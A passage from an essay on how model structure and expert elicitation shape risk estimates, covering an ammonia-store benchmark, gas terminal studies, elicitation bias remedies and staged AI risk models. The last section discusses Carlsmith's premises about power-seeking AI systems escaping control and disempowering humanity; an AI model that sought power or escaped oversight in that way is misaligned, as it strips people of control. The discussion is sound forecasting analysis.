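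The statistical finding is disputed. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a critique on the Stats and Society newsletter, calls the study faulty and argues that it could even count as evidence of no detectable bias, while accepting that the field may be biased. The 1,253 models come from only 71 teams, and models from the same team are not independent, so the result depends on fewer than 1,253 independent observations. Borjas went back to the public data because he suspected an effect of opinion where the original team had found none, and he had to decide how to group the teams and which comparisons to make. His reason for not holding the method constant is sound, but like the teams, he was choosing among defensible models of a known dataset with an expectation about the answer. A new experiment with the analysis fixed in advance would be a better test than further argument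 over this one.

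## How much structure moves an estimate

The immigration experiment gave many teams the same data and compared their answers. Engineers run similar tests, called benchmark exercises, in which several teams separately analyse the same industrial plant. These exercises can show how far honest estimates differ when analysts build their own models, and how much the differences shrink when the analysts share some assumptions. They can't show that interests shape models, because the teams gain nothing from a low estimate.

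European researchers have run such exercises since the 1980s. Aniello Amendola, one of the organisers, reported in 1986 on an early one about the reliability of engineered systems. Its main lesson, according to Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002), was that the error range each team gave for its own work was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' results, so a reader with only one team's report would have had too much confidence in it.

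### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Lauridsen and colleagues organised a later exercise called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001 with European Union funding. Seven teams, from a regulator, a consultancy, a university and several research institutes, analysed the same store of ammonia, a toxic gas, which supplied a fertiliser plant. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents and could question the staff. The organisers invented a denser population around the site than the real one, to make differences between the results easier to see.

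In the first round, each team used its own methods to estimate the area within which a permanent resident would face at least a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of being killed by an accident at the plant. If the areas are treated as circles, their radii ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so the largest covered about 110 times as much land as the smallest. The teams also estimated how many people would die in an accident of a size expected once in 100,000 years, with results from 20 to 2,000.

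Missing pathways explain little of this. The teams searched for hazards in different ways and chose scenarios that differed considerably in detail, but all of them found the most important hazards. When the organisers later rated each source of uncertainty from one to five stars, they gave differences in this first stage only two. That is evidence against omission always being the most powerful structural choice, but ammonia is a familiar substance and the teams had no reason to leave anything out. If competent analysts usually find the main hazards of a familiar plant, an owner whose model of such a plant lacks one can less plausibly blame oversight.

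The definition of the scenarios was the only five-star source. For example, all the teams analysed a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, but they meant different events by it. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, so that ammonia escaped only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. In calm weather, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to 4,755 metres. A summary table that listed only "tank rupture" would have hidden the disagreement about what the event was.

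One team's method differed even more, counting how many independent faults had to occur before an accident could happen instead of estimating frequencies. The team ranked the bursting of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents and a break in the ship's loading arm, the jointed pipe that connects the ship to the plant, among the least likely. The six teams that estimated frequencies all ranked the tank burst among the least likely, and four of them ranked the loading arm break as the most likely. Counting safeguards ignores how good each one is, so a single very reliable safeguard looks worse than two poor ones. The six teams agreed fairly well on which accidents were most and least likely, even though their figures were far apart.

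### What shared assumptions changed

The organisers then traced the causes of the differences in frequency. For a break in the 8-inch feed pipe, one team analysed 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000 metres, which alone makes a break 100 times as likely. For a 10-inch pipe, one team assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year round.

For a second round, the organisers set each pipe's length at 10 metres and fixed the hours of use for three pipes and the numbers of ship deliveries, truck deliveries and pressurised tanks in use. The teams still chose their own failure rates and decided which causes of failure to count. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimated frequency to the lowest in each round, calculated from the published figures of the six teams that gave frequencies.

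| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest, own assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest, shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant breaks | 12 | 19 |
| 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank breaks | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's loading arm fails | 1,400 | 620 |
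| Truck's loading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The shared assumptions removed about half of the average spread for the pipes, measured on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten counts equally, but none on average for the loading arms and tanks. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly a factor of 10 to 100, apart from the truck's loading arm, but their figures for the ship's loading arm and the truck's tank are also outside that range. The spread for the truck's tank grew much wider because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold between rounds, an increase that Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain.

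The drop for the pipes probably overstates how much real risk studies differ. The organisers attributed part of the first-round spread to flaws in the exercise, because the accident descriptions were ambiguous and the teams had little contact with the plant's staff. An analyst working for the owner could ask how many hours a year a pipe is in use, but would still have to decide how much pipe to include in the study, which is a matter of scope.

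The estimates for the truck's loading arm show how hard it is to separate the effect of structure from the effect of numbers. One team split the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck that moves during unloading, a defective flange (the joint between two pipes) and a badly made connection. Published failure data covered only the mechanical break, so the team guessed the rest, and its guesses made up most of the total. It estimated about one accident in 4,800 deliveries, while the lowest estimate was one in 67 million. The organisers called the high figure exceptionally pessimistic. Without it, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest falls from 14,000 to 40. The high estimate depended on both a longer list of causes and high guesses for them, so the gap can't be attributed to structure or numbers alone. The comparison also doesn't show which team was right.

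The organisers found that frequencies generally varied more than consequences did, and took this as a reason to pay particular attention to the quality of failure data. But they also concluded that the definition of scenarios, together with input assumptions and simplifications, was probably the most important source of uncertainty. The stars were also a judgment, because the organisers could measure only the uncertainty from input numbers and had to assess the rest qualitatively.

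### Rival studies of gas terminals

Around 1980, researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria studied disputes over liquefied gas terminals in four countries. *Risk Analysis and Decision Processes* (Kunreuther, Linnerooth and colleagues, 1983) covers these disputes. Many of the analysts who assessed the terminals worked for parties to a real decision, unlike the ammonia teams. Where the three studies of Oxnard in California gave a figure for expected deaths, the figures differed 380-fold. Mandl and Lathrop (1983), in *Liquefied Energy Gas Terminal Risk*, compared studies of other sites, including Point Conception, a remote stretch of the Californian coast, and Mossmorran in Scotland. The table combines their comparison with the list of clients in their earlier working paper, *Assessment and Comparison of Liquefied Energy Gas Terminal Risk* (1981).

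| Site and study | Prepared for | Parts covered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Conception, Science Applications | The applicant | Ships, transfer pipes, storage tanks | Extremely low risk |
| Point Conception, Arthur D. Little | State utilities commission | Ships, transfer pipes, storage tanks | Very low risk |
| Point Conception, federal energy regulator's staff | The regulator itself | Ships | Similar to natural hazards, so acceptable |
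| Mossmorran, Cremer and Warner | Three local councils | Ships, transfer pipes, storage tanks | No reason to doubt it could be acceptable |
| Mossmorran, local action group | The group itself | Ships | High for individuals compared with other man-made risks |

At Point Conception, the applicant's consultants gave the lowest overall estimate, although Mandl and Lathrop rank the consultants' study as the most complete of the three. It was the only one to consider several storage tanks rupturing from one cause. The federal staff counted only ship accidents and still produced the highest estimate. At Mossmorran, the action group also covered less of the terminal than the councils' consultants but reached a more alarming conclusion. How much a study included would therefore have been a poor guide to whether its estimate was high or low.

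The estimates for Point Conception differed most in the yearly probability that a ship accident would spill gas. The federal staff put it about 10,000 times higher than the applicant's consultants did. Expected deaths are roughly proportional to this probability, so that difference alone would have separated the overall estimates by a similar factor. The overall estimates were closer because the federal staff made less cautious choices elsewhere. For instance, the staff counted 15 people as exposed, while the applicant's consultants counted 90, although the consultants had assumed a larger terminal than the one later planned.

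The studies calculated the spill probability in different ways, though the summary tables show only the resulting numbers. The applicant's consultants modelled ships as moving at random shortly before a collision and adjusted the result to match accident records from several harbours. The other two studies started from past accident rates and adjusted them for gas tankers. The 10,000-fold gap in spill probability is therefore a difference in an input to the overall terminal model, but it partly reflects differences in the structure of the calculations behind that input.

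Models of drifting gas also disagreed about how far the cloud from a spill could travel downwind and still catch fire. In stable air with a wind of about 11 kilometres an hour, the Arthur D. Little model predicted that the cloud from a 25,000-cubic-metre spill would stay flammable for 20 kilometres. The applicant's model predicted 2 kilometres for a larger spill in a similar wind. The federal staff's model predicted that clouds would travel further as the wind dropped, and the applicant's model predicted the opposite. Yet a reviewer for the US Coast Guard compared the applicant's model with Arthur D. Little's and concluded that they agreed within their ranges of uncertainty, so a consultant could have defended either one.

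The studies also made different assumptions about how a cloud would kill people. The three for Point Conception counted only deaths from heat, while a Dutch study of a terminal at Eemshaven attributed all deaths to buildings that collapsed in an explosion. Arthur D. Little and the federal staff calculated deaths only for clouds that caught fire where they formed, which leaves out clouds that drift over a town before igniting. None of the studies considered sabotage, regardless of who paid for them.

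All the studies described their estimates as on the high side, but none was consistently more cautious than the others. Combining the most cautious choice on each point from the three Point Conception studies would have produced a total well above any of theirs. Mandl and Lathrop concluded that analysts' decisions could change a result so much that it might depend more on the analysts' inclinations than on the site or the technology. They thought clients' expectations probably explained some of the differences, but acknowledged that they could not substantiate this.

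### When the structure stays fixed

Comparing the two channels also requires knowing how far estimates differ when the structure stays the same and people choose only the numbers. The second-round results for the pipes at the ammonia store come fairly close to this case. With the length of pipe settled, the highest estimate was 6 to 44 times the lowest, and part of that spread still came from disagreement about which causes to count. The 10-inch pipe shows the contrast most clearly, with the spread falling from 20,000-fold to sixfold.

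Several of the gas terminal studies used the same formula for the chance that a drifting cloud catches fire. If each person in its path has a probability p of igniting it, perhaps with a car or an oven, the chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Estimates of p ran from about 0.01 to 0.1. If a cloud reached 130 people, roughly the population within 10 kilometres of Point Conception, the lower value would give a 73% chance of fire and the higher one near certainty. A tenfold increase in p raises the estimated chance of fire by less than half.

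In a densely populated place, an analyst who lowered the probability p to make a terminal look safer might instead raise the estimated number of deaths. About 43,000 people lived within 10 kilometres of a planned terminal at Wilhelmshaven in Germany, so a drifting cloud would almost certainly catch fire at some point. With a low value of p, the cloud would cover more of the population before it ignited.

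These examples don't show that numbers always matter less than structure. NASA's managers changed the estimated risk of a booster failure nearly 3,000-fold by replacing one figure, a larger change than the shared assumptions made for most of the accidents at the ammonia store. For the store's tanks and loading arms, large differences remained after the teams had agreed on how often this equipment was used.

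Some of those remaining numerical differences also involved judgments about the equipment. Two teams took a failure rate for the refrigerated tank from the same published source, but their figures differed by a factor of 50, probably because one team classed it as a tank with a protective outer shell and the other as a full-containment tank. A reviewer checking either figure against the source would have found that the team had copied it correctly.

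Neither the ammonia exercise nor the gas terminal comparison measured the two channels separately. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that this is difficult because isolating the effect of structure would require every team to put the same data into its own model, and models with different lists of events need different data. Organisers could more easily fix the list of pathways, ask the teams only for probabilities, and compare the spread of their estimates with that of teams free to build the whole model themselves. To learn how interests affect the estimates, they would also have to vary who pays for them.

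On the evidence from these plants, structural choices can move an estimate at least as much as the input numbers can, and far more for some accidents. The banks' behaviour suggests that some interested parties take advantage of this, although the wide differences between honest teams don't prove it. But an owner might not have to influence an analyst at all. One of the ammonia teams gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents in the first round and drew the largest danger zone, so the owner would have got a smaller zone by hiring any of the others.

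## Why corrections to elicited probabilities miss the structure

Analysts have known for decades that experts give biased probabilities, and they have a standard set of corrections. Nearly all of these apply to an expert's answer to a question, so they can't correct for the omission of a pathway that nobody asked about.

### Where the taxonomy looks for motive

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt divide the modelling of an uncertain quantity into three steps and list the biases and remedies that belong to each.

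| Step | Cognitive biases | Motivational biases | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the quantity and the events behind it | Availability, oversimplifying the problem, omission, overconfidence | Confirmation | Prompts for missing events, group work, creativity exercises |
| Assess the probabilities | Anchoring, availability, equalising, overconfidence, scaling | Desirability, emotional reaction | Probability training, several experts, counterfactuals, hypothetical bets |
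| Combine the probabilities | Anchoring, overconfidence | Desirability | Balanced groups, individual and group sessions, counterfactuals, hypothetical bets |

Desirability biases arise when experts misjudge a probability because they want or dread the outcome, or favour one of the options. They appear only in the second and third steps. The only motivational bias in the first step is confirmation bias, the desire to confirm what one already believes. This describes an engineer who is sure the plant is safe and looks only for evidence that agrees, but it is a less accurate description of a manager who suspects that the flood is serious and does not want to pay for a sea wall.

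An analyst who follows this scheme will treat a short list of events as a failure of imagination and ask the experts for extreme or unusual scenarios. That helps when people have forgotten a pathway, but not when they know about it and prefer to leave it out. TEPCO, for example, did not need help thinking of a tsunami, because its engineers had already calculated one. The analyst starts to watch for wishful thinking only after the list of events is finished.

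The placement probably reflects what psychologists have studied. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt say that research on how people generate events is rather limited. When they discuss choices between options, they accept that people may exclude the rivals of an option they prefer, although they found only anecdotal evidence of this. The same reasoning applies to events, since a company that wants to build a gas terminal has as much reason to leave out a ship collision as a rival site. But they define the bias as a distortion of probabilities, consequences, values or weights, and an event that nobody listed has none of these to distort.

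Three years later they revised the taxonomy in a chapter of *Elicitation* (Dias, Morton and Quigley, 2018). They left every individual bias at the same step and added five group biases, such as groupthink, to all three steps. One of the five, escalation of commitment, in which groups keep supporting a failing course of action, comes close to a motive for omission. A team that has defended a plant for years might resist adding a new hazard for the same reason. A later collection edited by Seifert, *Behavioral Decision Analysis*, sorts research by whether people are predicting or deciding, and whether they do so alone or in groups, but neither distinction separates building a model from supplying its numbers.

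In *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021), Burgman, Layman and French point out that structured methods for group judgment were designed to estimate single parameters. Individual analysts usually choose the model's structure, with no comparable protection against their own biases.

### What each remedy corrects

Elicitation guidelines advise choosing questions carefully because experts' time is scarce. According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of guidance on structured expert elicitation, several recommend asking about quantities whose uncertainty would affect the model or the decision. A pathway missing from the model might affect the decision a great deal, but analysts can't ask about it until someone thinks of it.

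**Calibration training** aims to improve the probabilities and ranges that experts state. Experts are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so training tries to widen them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that tools against overconfidence have had limited success. Changing the form of the question helps somewhat. Experts are less overconfident when asked how likely the true figure is to fall below a given value than when asked for the value that matches a given probability.

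In the plant from the first section, pathways A and B each cause harm once in 100,000 years and pathway C once in 10,000 years. Suppose the model contains only A and B, and a trained expert allows for each being up to ten times as likely as the best estimate. The range for the total then extends to 2 in 10,000 a year and happens to include the true figure of 1.2 in 10,000. But the expert widened the range because of doubts about A and B, and it would be just as wide if C were a hundred times as dangerous.

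**Asking several experts the same questions** can reveal bias where their answers differ. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using experts with differing views to counter every motivational bias they list. If the owner's expert halves the estimated risk from pathway B and a campaigner's expert doubles it, the reader can see the fourfold gap and investigate it. Neither expert mentions pathway C because neither was asked about it, and the reader may mistake their silence for agreement.

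Some procedures let experts do more than supply probabilities. In a large nuclear risk study, the experts first met to discuss their concerns about each issue, then studied it separately and met again to compare approaches. They then gave their probabilities, which the analysts averaged. An expert could have raised a missing pathway at the first meeting, but it would have changed the total only if whoever controlled the model agreed to add it.

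Roger Cooke developed a method for **weighting experts by test questions**. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe how it scores experts on quantities from their own field whose true values the analysts know or will learn. An expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities should miss about two, so one who misses ten is far too confident. The analysts then give more weight to the experts who did well.

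Weighting experts by their performance on test questions does improve the numbers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and performance weighting gave more accurate and more informative results than equal weighting. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance that the scores can mislead if the test questions are unrepresentative or too narrow. For example, an oceanographer who knows about tsunamis might get little weight if the questions are about pump failures. But the weights apply only to answers about listed pathways, so even giving the oceanographer all the weight would not add a tsunami to a model that lacks one.

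**Decomposition** splits a hard question into easier ones. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend it to counter wishful thinking, because experts who judge each small step realistically have less room to reach the total they want. But someone has to choose the parts, and if they leave one out, decomposition can make the omission worse. An expert asked about the total risk might allow for a flood they half remember reading about, but would leave it out if asked separately about A and B, because neither question covers it.

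One suggestion is to decompose a question in more than one way, which could help. One analyst might list the causes of an accident while another lists the equipment that could fail. A flood missing from the list of causes might still show up in the failure records of pumps in low-lying rooms. The comparison is less useful if the same team draws up both lists with the same blind spot.

Disclosing interests affects how much readers trust a named person. Dias and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest may narrow the views of industry experts, especially those who depend on powerful stakeholders for their income. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt assume that organisations can deal with the most obvious motivational biases by selecting experts and decision-makers carefully, and propose that experiments focus on less obvious, often subconscious ones.

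Selecting impartial experts protects the answers from bias, but those experts often didn't write the questions. An owner could draw up the list of pathways and then hire impartial experts to supply the probabilities. The experts' declarations of interest would be truthful, and they would lend credibility to a list the experts didn't make. A reader also couldn't use the owner's disclosure to work out how far to adjust the total, because the owner would declare the same interest whether the list omitted pathway A or the far more dangerous pathway C.

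### A perfect score for an estimate six times too low

A scoring rule grades experts by comparing their probabilities with what happened, and is designed so that they expect their best score when they report what they believe. One common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

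Suppose an expert answers all four questions in the model that lists only A and B.

| Question | Expert's answer | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A's initiating event in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that harm follows it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of B's initiating event in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that harm follows it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

This expert's expected score is the best possible, but the model's total is 2 in 100,000 a year, while the true risk is 12 in 100,000.

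The score adds up one result for each question asked, so it would be the same whether pathway C was harmless or caused an accident every decade. Better training or stronger incentives can't help, because the expert already answers those questions correctly. A second expert estimates the risk from pathway B at twice its true value, but insists on adding C and estimates it correctly. This expert scores worse on the original four questions but gets a total of 13 in 100,000, only 8% too high.

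Scoring rules are also fairly weak against motivated answers to the questions they do cover. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the evidence for them mixed, largely because they barely penalise moderate errors. An expert who gives the true 1% for the last question in the table expects an average score of 0.0099. Halving the answer to 0.5% changes the expected score to 0.009925, which is about a quarter of one percent worse. That penalty would hardly deter an expert whose client wants a low figure.

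### Questions that can reach a missing pathway

Some elicitation questions cover pathways that the model omits. The simplest is a direct question about the total risk, which lets the analyst compare experts' answers with the model's sum. If an expert puts the total at 1 in 10,000 a year and the model gives 2 in 100,000, the analyst can ask what accounts for the other 8 in 100,000.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt treat this kind of gap as an error to correct. People's probabilities for the parts of an event often add up to more or less than their probability for the whole, even when the parts don't overlap. They advise explaining that the figures must agree, or asking for the ratios between the parts and applying them to the total. With a missing pathway, either correction could hide the problem. An expert who accepts the model's sum gives up a nearly correct total. If the analyst uses ratios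 instead, A and B each get half of the expert's total, or 5 in 100,000, because they are equally likely. The total is then about right, but A and B each look five times as dangerous as they are, and the owner would spend money on them and leave C alone.

A gap between the experts' total and the model's doesn't prove that a pathway is missing, since a gap can also appear when the list is complete, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite no test of using it to find omissions. The gap is more informative if the experts give their total before they see the model's, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The experts also need to have no stake in the result, because a single overall figure is easy to skew, as NASA's managers showed with the shuttle's booster.

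Analysts can also ask for the probability of "all other causes" to get an estimate for the missing pathways, but the car-repair experiments showed that people set this probability far too low.

*Biases in Bias Elicitation* (Manzi and Forster, 2018) examines what happens when experts make random errors in estimating the size of a bias, such as the one caused by omitting a variable. Even when the experts' judgments have good statistical properties, the result can be biased because the quantities involved are nonlinear. For example, suppose the unlisted pathways really cause harm once in 10,000 years, and half the experts say once in 1,000 and half say once in 100,000. Each expert is wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, but the average of their probabilities is about five times too high. Manzi and Forster derive corrections for biases that arise from random error, but these would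 not help if every expert neglected the same unlisted causes.

A third possibility is to score forecasts of the final outcome, which depends on every pathway, listed or not. This works when outcomes are common enough to measure. Burgman and colleagues describe a test in which 13 European research groups estimated how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies after the Chernobyl accident. One group's estimates for 1989 were too low because it had wrongly assumed that the soil would be tilled, which would have left less caesium available to crops. Comparing the estimates with measurements revealed this faulty boundary condition. But the group was still right about the highest concentrations that year, because it had also exaggerated how much people differed and the two errors cancelled out. A good score on one outcome therefore doesn't show that the model is sound.

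For rare catastrophes, scoring forecasts by outcomes can reward the wrong model for a long time. Suppose one forecaster gives the plant's true risk of 12 in 100,000 a year and another gives the incomplete model's 2 in 100,000. Over 1,000 plant-years there is an 89% chance of no accident, in which case the second forecaster scores better. At the true risk, an accident would happen about once in 8,300 plant-years, or once in 21 years for a fleet of 400 such plants. Even with one accident in that time, the record would be only about 2.6 times as likely under the true figure as under the incomplete model's. Near misses are more frequent, but scoring them requires another list, this time of the events that count as near misses.

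The most direct exception is to let experts redraw the model. Burgman and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British modellers advised that shielding vulnerable people would reduce deaths, but their models left out the agency staff who worked in several care homes. More than 20,000 people died in care homes. Ian Hall, a scientist who advised the government, said afterwards that many academics and policymakers could probably have told the modellers how the homes were connected to the community, if anyone had asked. Nothing in this account suggests a motive, but no amount of calibration training would have corrected the omission.

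Analysts can elicit a model's structure from experts in several ways. At a workshop on forest fires in Australia, groups of people from different backgrounds each listed the causes of fire and drew the connections between them. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate, and the organisers could then compare what each had left out. Analysts can also ask experts, for every possible pair of factors, whether one affects the other. This produces larger diagrams than free drawing, but 20 factors make 190 pairs, and the experts can consider only factors already on the list.

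*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) presents software for building Bayesian networks in groups. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. Participants first work alone and anonymously, so that a senior member can't dominate, and then discuss their diagrams with a facilitator's help. They decide which causes to include as well as supplying the probabilities.

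In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using the BARD software or to work alone with ordinary office programs. On each of three reasoning problems, the teams scored on average 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the individuals, a very large effect. The trial can't separate the benefit of drawing a model from that of working in a team. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which is more relevant to structure, even a little structured discussion improved the diagrams people drew by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

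These results come from the system's developers. The US intelligence research agency that funded the work also arranged an independent trial, but so many volunteers dropped out that it ended early without usable data. In the developers' trial, the written scenarios supplied the evidence and the probabilities, so the teams had to connect the facts correctly, whereas analysts of a real plant must also think of facts that nobody has given them. No team gained from a low estimate, so the trial also doesn't show what would happen if the plant's owner chose the participants or made the final decision on which arrows to keep.

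## AI risk models built by advocates

There are no accident records of AI catastrophes, so anyone who estimates their probability has to choose most of the model's structure as well as its numbers. Many people who publish such models also argue for a policy, or work for organisations that do. Their disputes are easier to follow than those over gas terminals because the modellers usually publish their workings and answer critics in public. Much of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong or only one, what curve AI progress follows, and what to compare a new AI system with.

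### Required stages and alternative routes

A model made of required stages can give a low total even if no single stage is unlikely. If a catastrophe needs six things to happen, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Ten such stages give about 3%. Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If any one of five independent routes is enough and each has a 10% chance, the total is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Ten such routes give about 65%. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls the first kind of model conjunctive and the second disjunctive.

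Splitting a stage in two shouldn't change the overall probability. If a stage with a 70% chance consists of two equally likely steps, each must have a chance of about 84%, because the two chances have to multiply to 70%. An analyst who splits all six stages and assigns 70% to each of the twelve new ones lowers the overall probability from 12% to 1.4% without any new evidence.

The probabilities of later stages should also rise, because each stage that happens is evidence that the rest will. Suppose an analyst thinks the world is equally likely to be careless, with a 90% chance of each stage, or careful, with a 50% chance of each. The first stage then has a 70% chance. If it happens, the world is more likely to be careless, so the chance of the second stage rises to 76%. The third has an 81% chance if the first two happen, and the sixth has an 88% chance if the first five do. Multiplying all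 six probabilities gives 27%, more than twice the result of using 70% for every stage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the failure to make such adjustments the "multiple-stage fallacy". He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) reproduces a version in which Yudkowsky suggests that Silver pictured the later stages using his original view of Trump, not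 the view he would hold after watching Trump pass the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky also blames people's reluctance to give very high probabilities and their neglect of other ways to reach the outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so one of Silver's six stages was unnecessary. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

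One surprising nomination doesn't show that Silver's 2% was wrong, as the same account concedes. Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that people should not use the method at all, because multiplying conditional probabilities is a basic rule of probability and every event tree for a reactor relies on it. But reactor analysts have failure records for many of the stages, whereas someone estimating the risk from future AI has to imagine how reaching each stage would change their estimate for the next.

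*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how people can exaggerate a risk by listing routes, the opposite of the error of shrinking one by listing stages. The figure of 41% for five routes assumes that they are independent. If all five depend on the same cause and always occur together, the total is 10%. Someone who wants an alarming figure might also list "AI-assisted cyberattack" and "attack on the power grid" as separate routes, although many of the same events belong to both. This may raise people's estimates even if they add the figures correctly, since people in the car-repair experiment gave a branch a larger share when it was split in two.

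Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that when a catastrophe requires many stages and the probability of each is uncertain, worlds with very low risk will outnumber those with very high risk. Suppose each of six stages has either a 50% or a 90% chance, and the analyst tosses a separate coin for each. The average risk is 12%, but about two-thirds of the possible worlds fall below that average. If one coin decides all six stages, so that each world is either careful or careless throughout, half the worlds have a risk of 1.6% and half have 53%. The range for each stage is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the model links the stages.

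Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. The AI researcher Erik Jenner objected to a staged model that used survey answers, arguing that one careful person might avoid the fallacy but a large group would include many who had never thought about it. If someone answers "about half" to six questions in a row, multiplying the answers gives an overall probability of about 1.6%, whatever the respondent thinks about AI.

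### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents one of the most widely discussed staged models. Joe Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on reducing AI risk. He estimated the probability that by 2070 people would permanently lose power to AI systems that had escaped their control. He divided the question into six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, and their probabilities multiply to about 5%.

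Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, reviewed the estimate and gave his own figures. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, used funding from Open Philanthropy to ask a group of experienced forecasters about the same premises.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans ahead and could gain real power | 65% | 85% | 80% |
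| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone has lost power for good | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 69% | 1% |

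The overall estimates range from 1% to 69%. Everyone used the same six premises, so structure can't explain the gap. Changing the number of premises had much less effect. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) argues that the structure of Carlsmith's argument lowered his estimate. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability of about 50%, and these multiply to 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is close to the midpoint of those figures on a logarithmic scale, and worried that Carlsmith's probabilities mostly reflected the format.

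Carlsmith's individual figures don't fit that explanation well. Their geometric average rises from 36% with three premises to 61% with six, as it should when someone splits stages and adjusts the probabilities properly. But he chose the three figures after he had chosen the six and tried to keep them consistent, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

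The forecasters' answers hint at what such a test might find. Their six figures multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the overall probability they gave, though combining many people's answers separately for each premise can produce such a gap by itself. On a question without stages, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070. That question covers 130 more years and doesn't require all six premises, so removing the stages explains only part of the increase, if any.

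Soares thought the choice of which outcome to divide into stages mattered more than the number of stages. Carlsmith had also presented his argument in reverse, as six ways for humanity to be fine, but Soares pointed out that this was still the same model. He suggested instead listing what survival requires. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares stressed that these weren't his own figures and were meant only to show how a cautious-looking person could reach a high estimate of risk.

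Carlsmith replied, in comments printed beside the review, that people might survive without all three. A 30% chance of survival in that case would double their total chance to about 46%. He also argued that some claims do need many things to be true. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a very low probability, even from someone who distrusts long lists. A model should divide an argument where its real uncertainties are.

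The two agreed on more than their totals suggest. Carlsmith accepted that a shared factor, such as very fast AI progress or general incompetence in government, could make several premises true together, but he didn't see why the technical difficulty of the problem should depend much on when the technology arrives or how well society responds. Both accepted that catastrophes could also happen without all six premises, for instance if a company deployed a dangerous system by accident or researchers built one out of curiosity. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such cases and doubted that they made up anywhere near half of the risk. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, rather than reaching a lasting state of safety, may lead people to underestimate the risk.

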